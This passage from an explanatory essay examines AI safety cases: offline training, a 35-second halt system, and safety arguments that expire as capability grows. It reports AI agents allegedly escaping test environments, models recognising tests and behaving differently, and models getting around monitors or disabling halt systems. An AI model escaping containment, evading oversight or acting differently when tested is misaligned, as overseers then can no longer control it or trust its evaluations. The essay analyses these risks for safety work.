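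Training without the internet is a deeper change than adding another rule about what a model may do online. If there is no connection, nobody has to predict which websites a model might misuse. The safety argument then depends on the connection being absent, and the September failure shows that a configuration error can make that assumption false. Using models to search for a way out is a sensible check, though a more capable model might find one they missed. On the day OpenAI published its account, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from test environments.

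OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system becomes unavailable, output from the most advanced research models stops as well. This is default deny, so a model can't keep running by disabling the system. But as with the 60-second stop button, the argument also assumes that nothing irreversible happens in the time it takes to notice a problem plus 35 seconds. That assumption can fail in a computer attack. The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm of 2003 at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, so it could have grown about 17-fold in 35 seconds.

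The internet ban also ends when training ends. Employees use approved models that have access to the internet and the company's systems, so from then on safety depends on the alignment tests, the monitors and the review.

### Assumptions with an expiry date

Some assumptions in these arguments become less likely to be true as models improve, even if nobody makes a mistake. In a 2024 paper called Safety Cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types, which makes it easier to see when each might fail:

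| Argument for safety | What could make it expire |
|---|---|
| The AI isn't able to cause a catastrophe. | The AI becomes more capable. |
| Outside measures would stop it. | It learns to get around them, or people can no longer follow what it is doing. |
| It could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. | It learns to recognise tests and behaves differently in them. |
| Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. | The advisers become too advanced for people to check. |

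METR's agreement with Anthropic rests mostly on the argument in the top row, which is the easiest to test and probably the first that will stop holding. Developers would then need the other arguments, which are getting harder to make in some ways. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic says its own case is also limited because a model might recognize a test without anyone detecting it.

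A developer can only roughly estimate how long an argument from inability will last. Suppose a model would need to be eight times as capable, on some measure, to cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. If that measure doubles every four months, the margin lasts a year. If AI speeds up research so that the measure doubles every two months, the margin lasts six months. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI improves, a dependence Yudkowsky wanted designers to avoid.

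Developers may also notice late that they have lost a safety margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk.

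Greater AI capability affects the other proposals differently. A proof remains valid however capable the AI becomes, but the world model it relies on can go out of date once the AI can do things the model leaves out. A Scientist AI might even become a better guardrail as it becomes more capable, provided it doesn't acquire goals.

A safety case can at least state when it stops applying. Anthropic's 2025 pilot partly did this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company argued its conclusion also held for future models, but only within a specified scope. OpenAI similarly reviews a model again before each new stage gives it more access. But a model can also become more dangerous without changing stage, for example when employees give it new tools, so a developer would need to repeat the review whenever a fact in the argument changes.
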